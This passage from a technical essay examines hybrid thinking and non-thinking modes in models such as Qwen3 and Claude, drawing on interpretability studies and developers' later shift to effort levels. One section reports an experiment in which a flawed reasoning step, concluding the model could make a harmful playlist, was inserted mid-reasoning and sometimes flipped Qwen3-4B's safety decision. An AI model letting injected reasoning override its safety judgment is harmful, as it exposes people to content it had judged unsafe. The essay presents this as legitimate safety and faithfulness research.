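A curve of average success would hide this change in behaviour, but the change isn't one of policy. A model might find a plausible plan early in its reasoning and check it later, so a cap that falls between those steps would produce confident mistakes from a single policy. The comparison also isn't between reasoning and no reasoning, since the game's instructions told every agent to write out its thoughts in plain prose before acting, even with thinking off.

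### Models that do not stop

A reasoning model normally ends its own thinking by writing a closing marker. Kojic and colleagues found that two small hybrids, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, failed to do this on a noticeable share of prompts in thinking mode and kept reasoning until they ran out of space. Without a cap on thinking, their benchmark scores were close to zero. The researchers therefore cut off thinking at 32,000 tokens for every thinking model in their comparison. They chose this limit arbitrarily because Qwen recommends none for models of this size.

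Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own replies. That is plausible for Qwen3-4B, which learned both modes by copying a larger model. Reinforcement learning with a length limit directly trains a model to finish, because an endless reply gets no reward. When a model learns by copying, the closing marker is one token among thousands, and missing it brings no extra penalty.

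If this is right, knowing how to reason and knowing when to stop are partly separate skills. That fits the switch reading, in which a model can lose control over its reasoning and still be able to reason. A cap would then stop the reasoning when the model should have stopped by itself.

JetBrains' test settings may also have contributed. It ran the models at a temperature of 0 in nearly all its tests. At that setting, a model that starts to repeat itself can easily get stuck, because no random choice breaks the loop. Repeating the tests at Qwen's own setting of 0.6 would show how often these small models fail to stop when their word choices are partly random.

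## What differs inside the network between the modes

Comparing answers can show that the mode changes what a model writes, but not how the network produces the change. Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations, the intermediate numbers passed between layers, or alter them and see what the model does. Several groups did this with Qwen3 in 2025 and 2026, and others with reasoning models that have only one mode.

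### Reading and changing activations

For every token, each layer of Qwen3-8B passes on a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A steering vector is a direction in that space that they add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The usual recipe takes the average activations on text that shows the behaviour and subtracts the average on text that doesn't:

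$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + a\,v$$

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the altered one, and a sets the strength of the change. For example, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that adding a backtracking vector made two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

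A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that splits activations into separate features. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each d<sub>i</sub> is the fixed direction of one feature, z<sub>i</sub> is how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant. Nearly all the z<sub>i</sub> values are zero. One feature in a reasoning model is most active in passages such as "Wait, let's see".

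A third tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the text or the answer from the activations alone.

### Why different activations prove little

A probe could almost certainly tell Qwen3's two modes apart with perfect accuracy, because any change in the text changes the activations. It would only need to detect the empty thinking block in the prompt or the word "Wait" in the reply.

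Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a probe can score perfectly and still be misleading. Their "modes" were deduction, induction and abduction, and Qwen3-14B had thinking turned off throughout. They used 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, drawn from a different benchmark for each. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning every time. They then removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance.

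They conclude that the probe had detected only format. That goes a little too far, because each benchmark stood for exactly one kind of reasoning. Removing information about the benchmark also removes information about the kind of reasoning, so the probe would fall to chance even if the model did reason in three different ways. The experiment does show that data like this can't settle the question.

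Broader measures of activity have the same weakness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B's base version with its two modes, using a score based on how activations change as the model works. On one set of problems, the score rose from the base model to non-thinking mode and again to thinking mode. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose from the base model to non-thinking mode but fell back to the base model's level in thinking mode. The score therefore depends on the task as well as the mode.

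Researchers can avoid the problem by having the model read identical text in both modes, or by altering its activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### Features in a model with only one mode

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed feature-by-feature comparison, bases its main result on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was not trained as a hybrid. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The paper's "NoThinking" condition is a prompt that keeps the thinking block empty.

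The researchers trained one autoencoder for each condition on activations from layer 13, with 65,536 features in each dictionary. They then compared the 20 features that were most active overall in each condition:

| Measure | Thinking | Thinking block kept empty |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | about 9.0 | about 11.7 |
| Highest activation | about 75 | about 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 19 | about 17.5 |
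| Top feature's share of the 100 strongest tokens, easy problems | 82% | 37% |
| Same, medium problems | 96% | 83% |
| Same, hard problems | 100% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues describe thinking as sparse and intense, relying mostly on a few features, and direct answering as more diffuse. The leading feature in thinking responded to trial and error and to phrases like "isn't working", while the leading one in direct answering responded to mathematical typesetting.

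Those are roughly the features one would expect from the text, since exploratory reasoning is full of "wait" and written-up solutions are full of formulas. Using a separate autoencoder for each condition further weakens the comparison. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding that large autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30 percent of their features, so two trained on different text would find different features even if the model worked the same way throughout. A single autoencoder trained on both conditions would have been a fairer test. The contrast also nearly vanishes on hard problems, where one feature dominates in both conditions.

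The researchers also suppressed each of the three most active thinking features while the model wrote its thinking block. Replies grew 107 to 454 percent longer and became more repetitive, and the model almost stopped putting its final answer in the required box. Suppressing one feature added 34 reflective words and phrases per thousand tokens, and suppressing another removed 19.

So the features matter to thinking, but the damage from suppressing them looks general. Showing that they belong to thinking alone would require suppressing them during direct answers too and finding little effect. The two-policy reading needs this kind of evidence that one mode uses large parts of the network that the other doesn't.

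The model in this study had no trained non-thinking mode, yet its activations differed between the two conditions in all the ways the table lists. Similar differences in a true hybrid would therefore not be evidence that it had learned two policies.

### Where the two modes part in Qwen3

Zhu and colleagues note that when a developer turns off thinking in Qwen3 through the template, the prompts for the two modes differ only in the empty thinking block at the end. Attention covers only earlier tokens, so that block cannot affect how the network processes the question before it. The activations on the question are therefore identical in both modes, including any that represent its topic or whether the request is dangerous. In a model where the flag that sets the mode comes before the question, these activations could already differ.

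Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, relied on this kind of sharing without testing it. They gave Qwen3-4B requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful. They used the average difference between the model's non-thinking activations on unsafe and safe requests to define a direction, and measured how closely each step of its reasoning in thinking mode aligned with it. Reasoning about unsafe requests started out much closer to that direction than reasoning about safe ones, so a direction learned in one mode carries information in the other.

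The researchers also inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning, such as one concluding that the model could make the playlist after all. When this changed the final decision, the safety measure shifted and stayed there for several steps; otherwise, it soon returned to its earlier course. Li and colleagues list their assumption that the two modes match as a limitation, and suggest computing a separate direction for each. Some match was close to guaranteed, because both modes process the request identically.

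Qwen's two modes have nearly equal scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but they often fail on different prompts. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) found that across five sizes of Qwen3, between 10 and 20 percent of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other. With Qwen3-8B, thinking changed 5.2 percent of prompts from fail to pass and 6.5 percent from pass to fail. Thinking helped with instructions that need counting or planning, such as a total number of words, and hurt with those that require an exact form, such as using no commas. Much of the harm came from changes in the length of the answers. Among answers of similar length in both modes, the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

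Senthil Kumar then looked for the cause with activation patching, copying activations from the mode that had passed into the mode that had failed, one layer at a time and only for prompt tokens. No layer stood out, but at least one patch worked for 52 percent of the failures on exact form, where thinking had done harm, and for 31 percent of those on planning, where thinking would have helped.

The copying should have changed nothing, because it covered only positions that both prompts have, and in Qwen3's template the activations there should already be equal. The pattern of fixed answers is consistent with this doubt. When any copy fixed an answer, about 78 percent of the copies did, and it made almost no difference whether they came from attention or feed-forward blocks. Small numerical differences between two runs of the same model might explain the fixed answers better than anything about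 the modes. The finding that 10 to 20 percent of results changed doesn't depend on the patching, so it still stands.

### Identical text in both modes

Zhu and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. As in their measure of leakage, Qwen3 read the same replies after each of the two prompts, here using replies it had written in non-thinking mode. At each token they compared the two full sets of next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

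$$\text{KL} = \sum_x p_{\text{thinking}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{thinking}}(x)}{p_{\text{non-thinking}}(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token x, and the result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. For the first token of the reply it was between 17 and 20, which means the two modes' probabilities were almost completely different. For later tokens it averaged only 0.02 to 0.03, so the probabilities were nearly the same.

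Small differences can still add up over a long reply. If thinking mode gives "Wait" a probability of 1 percent at some point and non-thinking mode gives it 0.05 percent, that alone produces a divergence of about 0.02. Over 2,000 tokens, those probabilities would produce about 20 uses of "Wait" in thinking mode and one in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's actual rates are close to this, with about 15 reflective words per 2,000 tokens in thinking mode and about one in non-thinking mode.

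On the strictest one-policy reading, the mode should make no difference once the text is fixed. Here it makes a small difference. But the comparison changes both the mode and the position of the text, because the same words sit inside an open thinking block in one case and after a closed one in the other. Thinking mode also ends with a visible answer after a closed block, so a single policy could explore while the block is open and write up its solution once the block is closed, whether the model or the prompt closed it. To separate these explanations, researchers could take the visible answers that follow real reasoning and check whether their activations are closer to those for text inside an open block or to those for non-thinking answers.

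### The heads that read the empty block

The empty block can influence the reply only through attention. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens, which sets how much information it takes from each. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads in 36 layers. Zhu and colleagues found that 91 percent of the heads put less than 1 percent of their weight on the four tokens of the empty block, and only seven heads put 10 percent or more there.

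They then blocked this attention in selected heads while the model read the recorded replies. They measured how far the middle-layer activations moved from their non-thinking average (0) towards their thinking average (1), and how much of the divergence in next-token probabilities disappeared.

| Change to Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode | Movement towards thinking | Divergence removed |
|---|---|---|
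| Empty block deleted from the prompt | 1.03 | 93% |
| Attention to the block cut in all heads | 1.11 | 89% |
| Cut in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% |
| Cut in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 3% |
| Cut in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% |
| Cut in a random 1% of heads | 0.00 | 0% |

About 58 heads therefore carry most of the signal that keeps the model in non-thinking mode, and about a dozen carry half of it. The 4-billion-weight model gave similar results. In the smallest model (1.7 billion weights), the top 5 percent of heads had nearly as much effect, but the top 1 percent, about four heads, moved the activations by only 0.11.

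This is close to what the switch reading predicts, which is that a few components respond to the mode marker. But the prompt alone doesn't settle the mode. Cutting attention to the empty block only from the reply's tokens was enough to shift the model towards thinking, so those tokens have to attend to the block to keep the model in non-thinking mode. The model wrote no text in this test, so the table doesn't show whether cutting these heads would make it reason at length.

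The same heads accounted for much of the change when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. Copying the output of a single head in layer 18 from the trained model into the original produced 44 percent of the shift towards thinking that the full training had produced. The shift from training was absent from the first ten layers and appeared at layers 12 to 14.

### Turning one mode into the other

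Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector could make Qwen3-8B think while the prompt was still set to non-thinking mode. They subtracted the model's average activations in non-thinking mode from its average activations in thinking mode, and added the difference at layer 18 for every token the model generated. The model answered each of 90 AIME problems once at each steering strength.

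| Strength | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Reflective words per reply | Replies finished within 32,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 2,800 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 3,600 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 6,200 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 46.7 | 9,200 | 32.6 | 99 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 15,800 | 81.2 | 76 |

Applying one vector at one layer raised the number of solved problems from 17 to 54, with the weights and prompt unchanged. Thinking mode itself scored 74 percent. The model evidently already had the ability to solve these problems in non-thinking mode, which is hard to reconcile with two separate mechanisms. The change was also gradual, with every strength of the vector producing behavior between the two modes.

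The vector came from different text in the two modes, so part of it may just encode a tendency to write words like "Wait". That tendency can't fully explain the rise in accuracy, because at a strength of 0.5 the steered model used about as many reflective words as the version trained by reinforcement learning but scored 29 percent, compared with 43 percent for that version.

A run with a random vector of the same size would have been a useful control. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that adding random noise to a reasoning model's activations also made it write "Wait" more often, in text that still made sense.

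Zhu and colleagues did include such controls in their experiment that reset part of the trained model's activations. That part had only eight dimensions at each layer. They also copied these dimensions from the trained model into the original, which raised the original's accuracy from 18.9 to 30.0 percent, half the gain from training. Copying the eight dimensions that capture the most variation of any kind raised it to 24.4 percent, and copying eight random ones raised it to 21.1 percent.

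Resetting only the single average direction removed 22 percent of the gain, while resetting all eight dimensions removed 75 percent. The signal for the mode therefore occupies a small number of dimensions, but more than one. It also runs through layers that both modes use, because an ordinary hybrid, unlike Wang and colleagues' Path-Lock Expert, has no separate blocks for each mode.

### What base models already have

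Steering can only bring out behaviour that the rest of the network is able to produce. Comparisons between base models and reasoning models show that the network may not be able to produce it.

Ward and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They fed both models the same chains of thought and took a direction from each model's layer 10 activations, about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked. The two directions were much alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack.

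The base model already has a direction in its activations that the reasoning model uses as a cue to backtrack, but this direction doesn't make the base model itself backtrack. It doesn't simply raise the probability of words like "wait". It is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it is at most one of several cues. This evidence comes from only one pair of models.

The two modes of a hybrid model can share a direction that has different effects in each. In a harder test, Zhu and colleagues added the thinking vector to Qwen3 in non-thinking mode, and the model reasoned at length and got more answers right.

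Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild a whole reasoning model out of its base model. They used a small autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they fitted a steering vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. They then ran the two models side by side on new problems. When both predicted the same next token, the system used it. When they differed, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and the system added that category's vector to the base model, which then generated the token.

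Venhoff and colleagues call this arrangement a "hybrid model". It consists of two networks, one writing and one deciding when to steer, and is not a hybrid in the sense of one set of weights with two modes. They measured how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{combined} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, for instance, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent, the combination 95.5 and the reasoning model 97.2. The combination closed 26.0 of 27.7 points, or about 94 percent. The averages over three mathematics tests depend heavily on how developers had trained the reasoning model:

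| Reasoning models | Training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, four sizes | Reinforcement learning only | about 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, four sizes | Imitation of another model's reasoning | about 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | about 20% |

In the first group, the system steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. In two of these models, replacing the steering vectors with random directions made the combination worse than the base model alone, and choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to 20 to 28 percent.

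The poor result for imitation agrees with Ward and colleagues' findings. The combination recovered almost nothing for their reasoning model, which is one of the four distilled models here. Imitation seems to create new mechanisms for using cues that the base model had but did not use. But Venhoff and colleagues add that their vectors may just fit such models poorly.

Qwen3's training combined both methods, as QwQ-32B's did. Based on these figures, much of Qwen3's thinking probably goes beyond what steering could elicit from its base model. That weakens the claim that training taught the model only when to reason. It is weaker evidence against the switch reading of a hybrid, which concerns two modes of the finished network. Qwen may have had to add new mechanisms for reasoning, but those mechanisms are in weights that non-thinking mode also uses.

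### Is the answer there before the reasoning?

Non-thinking activations might already contain the answer that thinking mode would reach, and the reasoning might only bring it out. Researchers could look for this with the probe described in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which predicts a model's final yes or no from its activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) adds a check at later points, where researchers interrupt the reasoning and force an answer. Both methods would suit Qwen3. If a probe could read the answer at the end of the question, that answer would be present in both modes, because their activations are identical at that point.

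In at least one case, the decision seems to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that reasons about whether to act or hold back. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a probe scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a classifier given only the text of the problem. At the end of the reasoning it scored 0.976, though it may partly have been picking up reasons the model had already written out. The low earlier scores are more informative, and they suggest that the reasoning helped determine the decision.

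Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's chain of thought and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. Their models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are not hybrids. When they copied one activation at a time from a late layer, 17 percent of the copies in Llama and 28 percent in Qwen led to the correct answer.

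They then built a direction for each question by taking the average of the activations that had worked and subtracting half the average of those that had failed. Before the model wrote anything, they turned its last activation to point in that direction. The table shows average accuracy over 25 tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46 | 52 |
| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
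| Immediate-answer prompt, turned towards the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Same, using one average direction per task | 46 | 50 |

The altered models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 for a full chain of thought. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide which activations had worked, so each direction could carry the answer into the new run. If the correct choice on a multiple-choice question is "B", an activation that makes the model write "B" would be enough. The short responses therefore don't prove that the models already had the answer. The average direction for a task, which can't carry any one question's answer, gave no improvement.

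The copying shows that a network answering immediately can use an activation it produced while reasoning, so it represents at least some information in a compatible form in both conditions. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3 would directly compare its thinking and non-thinking modes, as long as the researchers chose which activations to copy without looking at the correct answers.

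## What developers did with the two modes after 2025

Outside researchers can study only the hybrids that developers release, while developers can also compare versions they never publish. Their later products give some idea of what they concluded. This evidence is indirect, because a company changes many things between releases and may do so for reasons unrelated to how a network works. Qwen and Anthropic are the most useful cases, since both started with a hybrid in 2025 and then changed their approach.

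### Qwen's split and return

When Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced Qwen3 in April 2025, it presented the models as Alibaba's first hybrids. Less than three months later, on July 21, Alibaba released an "Instruct" version of the 235-billion-weight model with no thinking mode. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that the company announced on X that it was abandoning hybrid thinking and would train Instruct and Thinking models separately to get the best quality. In its documentation, Qwen credits community input and "insights from further research". Qwen's later releases brought the two modes back together, with one exception:

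| Date | Model | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Both in one model |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-2507 | Separate Instruct and Thinking models |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Both in one model |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Both in one model, with effort levels |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Thinking only |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Both in one model, with effort levels |

The split seemed to improve direct answers considerably. ActuIA reports that the new Instruct model scored 70.3 on the 2025 AIME, while the April hybrid had scored 24.7 without thinking and 81.5 with it. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, the Instruct model scored 93.1, slightly above even the hybrid's thinking mode (92.7). If sharing a network with a thinking mode had been holding direct answers back, separating the two raised the AIME score by about 46 points.

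That almost certainly overstates the effect of separating the modes. Alibaba made other changes in the same update, including increasing eightfold the amount of text the model can take in. The Instruct models also don't really answer directly. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that the 4-billion-weight one reasons at length in its visible answers. If the large one does the same, much of its gain came from reasoning in its visible answers, as the hybrid did in its thinking block.

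At the end of July, Alibaba split its 30-billion-weight model into two, releasing the Instruct model one day and the Thinking model the next. The blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal of the April approach. In his informal tests, the Thinking model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than the Instruct model but wrote a better Space Invaders game. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that thinking can make some answers worse even when the thinking model has its own weights.

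Qwen put both modes back into one model with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes three choices in the company's chat app. "Thinking" is for hard problems, "Fast" uses no tokens for thinking, and "Auto" lets the model adapt its thinking and use tools such as web search. Developers can turn thinking on or off with a parameter. The launch post attributes most of the improvement over Qwen3 to a large expansion of reinforcement learning, but gives no reason for combining the modes again.

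In Qwen3.5, the default mode depends on the model's size. The 2-billion-parameter model starts in non-thinking mode, according to the model card reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*, and *Qwen3.5 0.8B ONNX* gives the same default for the smallest model. The 4-billion-parameter model thinks by default, according to *Qwen3.5 Text-Only*. The smaller models probably default to non-thinking mode because they perform better in it. Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B was most accurate when it never used thinking, and small hybrids are prone to reasoning until they run out of space.

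### From a switch to effort levels

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, still lets developers turn thinking off, but they can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or xhigh (extra high, the default). Qwen still recommends different sampling settings for the two modes. By default, the model also keeps thinking blocks from earlier turns in its context, so a reply written with thinking off can still draw on reasoning from several turns before.

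Qwen warns that lower effort doesn't always save time on long tasks, because a model that analyses too little fails more often and has to retry. Suppose a developer repeats a task until it succeeds, each attempt uses t tokens, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The average cost is then

$$\text{tokens per completed task} = \frac{t}{p}$$

In a hypothetical example, an attempt at low effort uses 2,000 tokens and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while an attempt at high effort uses 4,000 tokens and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Low effort then takes an average of 5,000 tokens per completed task, and high effort takes about 4,400. The setting that uses the fewest tokens per reply can therefore be the wrong one for an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps.

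Turning thinking off can greatly reduce the number of tokens a model produces for a single question. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, tested everyday chat on Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the series. Turning thinking off cut the output from about 158 tokens to 5.

Qwen also released downloadable weights for a model of that size, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. According to the copy of its model card on Interfaze, every response starts with reasoning, and users can't turn this off. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max builds on this model, and Qwen lists support for non-thinking mode among the features added in the hosted version.

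The newest release, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on December 4, 2026. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists its settings as xhigh, high, low and off, with high as the default in one widely used software library. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) gives the same list, but TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives four levels plus off. Either way, "off" now looks like one end of a scale, but the model's behaviour may not change smoothly along it, because a developer can train each level on its own set of examples.

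### Junyang Lin's explanation

Junyang Lin, who led Qwen, announced on March 3, 2026 that he was stepping down, according to gmagazine. He then wrote *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* as an independent researcher. It is the fullest insider account of why Qwen split the modes.

Lin says that in early 2025 many people on the team wanted one system with adjustable effort, ideally set automatically to suit each prompt. He still thinks the idea was right. In his view, data was the harder problem in merging the two modes, although discussions of merging tend to focus on whether one set of weights, one chat template and one serving system can support both. The modes need different examples and reward different behaviour, he writes, and Qwen "did not get everything right" when it tried to merge them while also improving the quality and diversity of its training data.

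He says that both modes end up mediocre when a developer doesn't choose the merged data carefully. Thinking becomes noisy, bloated and indecisive, and direct answers become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive than customers want.

The Qwen team also saw that many business customers wanted to run large batches of routine work, such as rewriting text, labelling it, or extracting information in a fixed format. These customers wanted answers that were fast, cheap and easy to control, and a merged model had no obvious advantage for them. Separate models also let Qwen's teams work on each mode's data and training problems separately.

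Lin's account is informed testimony about interference. He saw experiments that outsiders haven't seen, and his admission of a mistake makes him more credible. But he gives no scores comparing a merged model with two separate ones trained on the same data. The problems he describes may also have different causes. Bloated thinking and expensive direct answers could come from a model that fails to keep the modes apart, while unreliable answers could mean that it has lost some ability. The switch reading easily explains the first kind of problem but not the second.

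Lin's account makes one version of the two-policy reading less plausible, the version in which two modes sharing weights always damage each other. Better data wouldn't fix that, but Lin blames the data and expects a careful merge to work. He praises other developers for trying one, and describes effort control in OpenAI's GPT models as "a policy over compute, rather than a binary switch". He also warns that long visible reasoning can be a sign that a model is using its effort badly. His essay covers the 2025 split but not Qwen3.5, which had reunited the modes a month before the essay was published, so we can't tell from it whether Qwen thought it had fixed the data.

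### How Anthropic took away the toggle

Anthropic kept both kinds of answer in one model throughout, but gradually took control of the choice away from developers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they turned thinking on and set a token budget. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its documentation for developers, shows what later models accept:

| Claude models | Thinking if the developer sets nothing | Token budget | Can developers turn thinking off? |
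|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Off | Yes, but Anthropic advises against it | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Off | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | No | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | No | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | No | Only thinking before the answer, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | On | No | No |

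For the models that still accept the old thinking budget, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens, and explains that its value goes into the prompt. The only strict cap is a separate limit on the whole reply. Claude's budget is therefore looser than Qwen3's, which software enforces by cutting off the thinking.

Starting with the 4.6 models, Anthropic replaced fixed thinking budgets with adaptive thinking. With a fixed budget, Claude thinks on every request. In adaptive mode, it decides whether to think and for how long, and at low effort it may skip thinking on easy questions. Researchers have used rewards to train small models to make the same choice. Developers had to turn adaptive thinking on themselves until Anthropic made it the default in Claude 5.

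The effort setting controls how much work goes into the whole reply, including the visible answer, while a separate thinking setting controls whether Claude reasons in a thinking block first. Developers who turn thinking off in Sonnet 5 can still ask for more or less effort. The original toggle tied the amount of work to where the model writes it, and Anthropic now in effect treats the two as separate.

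That separation fits the one-policy reading fairly well, since the same request for more work applies with or without a thinking block. But the separation comes from how the settings were designed, and Anthropic could have trained each combination separately.

Models that reject the off setting still give direct answers. When Claude skips thinking on a simple request, the reply contains no thinking block, so one set of weights still produces both kinds of answer. The developer can no longer require a direct one. Any interference from training both kinds into one network would remain, so the lack of an off setting isn't evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid that interference.

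Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* lists Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models whose thinking users can't turn off in the app. Developers can turn it off for both models through the API, the interface their software uses to send requests, so a missing switch in a product is very weak evidence about the network behind it.

Anthropic warns that with thinking off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text, so the tool never runs, or leaves internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in JSON, a structured data format. These models may have had less practice without thinking, just as SK Telecom's merged model garbled its thinking markers because it had less practice with thinking. Another possible cause is that the models normally work out which tool to use in the thinking block,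 and can't do so when thinking is off. This second cause would produce errors even if a model used a single policy for both modes. Anthropic hasn't given error rates for the two settings, which would at least show how large the problem is.

Adaptive thinking also makes it harder to compare the modes. Madur could ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 every moral question with and without thinking. But when a model chooses for itself whether to think, the replies with thinking and the replies without it answer different questions. The invented model from the discussion of mode collapse did better with thinking on both easy and hard questions. If it thought only on the hard ones, it would be 82 percent accurate with thinking and 96 percent without, so thinking would appear to make it less accurate.

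### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

Other large developers have also moved between switches and effort scales. Lin notes that DeepSeek's R1 was a pure reasoning model and that V3.1 later combined "Think & Non-Think" modes in a single model. OpenAI started with a separate reasoning model, o1, and its later GPT models offer graded effort. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models in Madur's tests, has a minimal setting but doesn't let users turn thinking off completely. These designs don't favour any of the three readings, because the way a model answers may change sharply partway along an effort scale, or may not change sharply when a switch is flipped.

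### Weighing the explanations

Business customers' demand for cheap direct answers, which Lin reported, can't alone explain the split. A hybrid with thinking turned off could have met that demand, because it costs the same to run per token as an Instruct model of the same size and design. Qwen must also have believed that the hybrid's direct answers were worse, longer or harder to control than a dedicated model's would be. Lin describes this, and it fits Alibaba's stated aim of better quality.

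One argument against splitting the modes into separate models is that serving both takes twice the memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 235 billion weights takes up 470 gigabytes, so two take up 940. This matters most to people who run models on their own machines. A large provider runs many copies anyway and can assign some to each mode, though it then has to predict demand for each. Qwen split the modes despite this drawback, so it presumably saw a gain in quality or in how quickly its teams could work.

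Interference is one possible source of that gain, but the controlled experiments found mostly a problem of control and only limited evidence of lost ability. Qwen's return to hybrids is also evidence against a fixed and severe conflict between the modes. Both modes of Qwen3.8-27B use the same ordinary feed-forward block in each layer, so Qwen didn't avoid the conflict by giving each mode its own weights, as Path-Lock Expert does. Qwen may still have accepted a small loss for the convenience of one model, and it hasn't released the matching single-mode models that could rule this out.

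Better training is a more natural explanation for the return, since Lin blamed the data for the earlier trouble. Qwen3's thinking examples had covered a much narrower range of tasks than its direct ones. For Qwen3.5, Alibaba expanded reinforcement learning to almost every task its researchers could think of. If that training used both modes, it would have removed much of this imbalance and made the model more likely to learn what the mode setting means. But Alibaba hasn't said how it divided the training between the modes, so this is a guess.

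The growing use of agents gives developers a reason to merge the two modes that is unrelated to interference. An agent may need to think a lot about one step and very little about the next. If it switches to a different network partway through, the new network has to process the whole conversation again. The agent may also lose its earlier reasoning, since some Claude models can't read other models' thinking blocks. A thinking toggle has a milder form of the same problem. Changing the setting on a Claude model changes the prompt, so the system can't reuse much of its stored processing. Some newer Claude models let developers change the effort level partway through without losing that stored processing.

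One model with an effort scale therefore suits agents better than either a pair of models or a hybrid with a simple switch. The timing is consistent with this, since Qwen and Anthropic both put more emphasis on long tasks as they added effort levels. Cost may also have played a part. When it launched Qwen3.5, Alibaba (2026) argued that cost holds most teams back and that agents with many steps make the problem worse. On this evidence, Qwen split the modes mainly because its direct answers weren't good enough, and probably merged them again because its training had improved and its customers' work had changed.

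Users can turn thinking off in the version of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B that Qwen hosts, but not in the version they can download. This is odd if one model with every setting is best. However, the downloadable version also can't handle images and video as the hosted one can, so Qwen may simply be keeping some features for paying customers.
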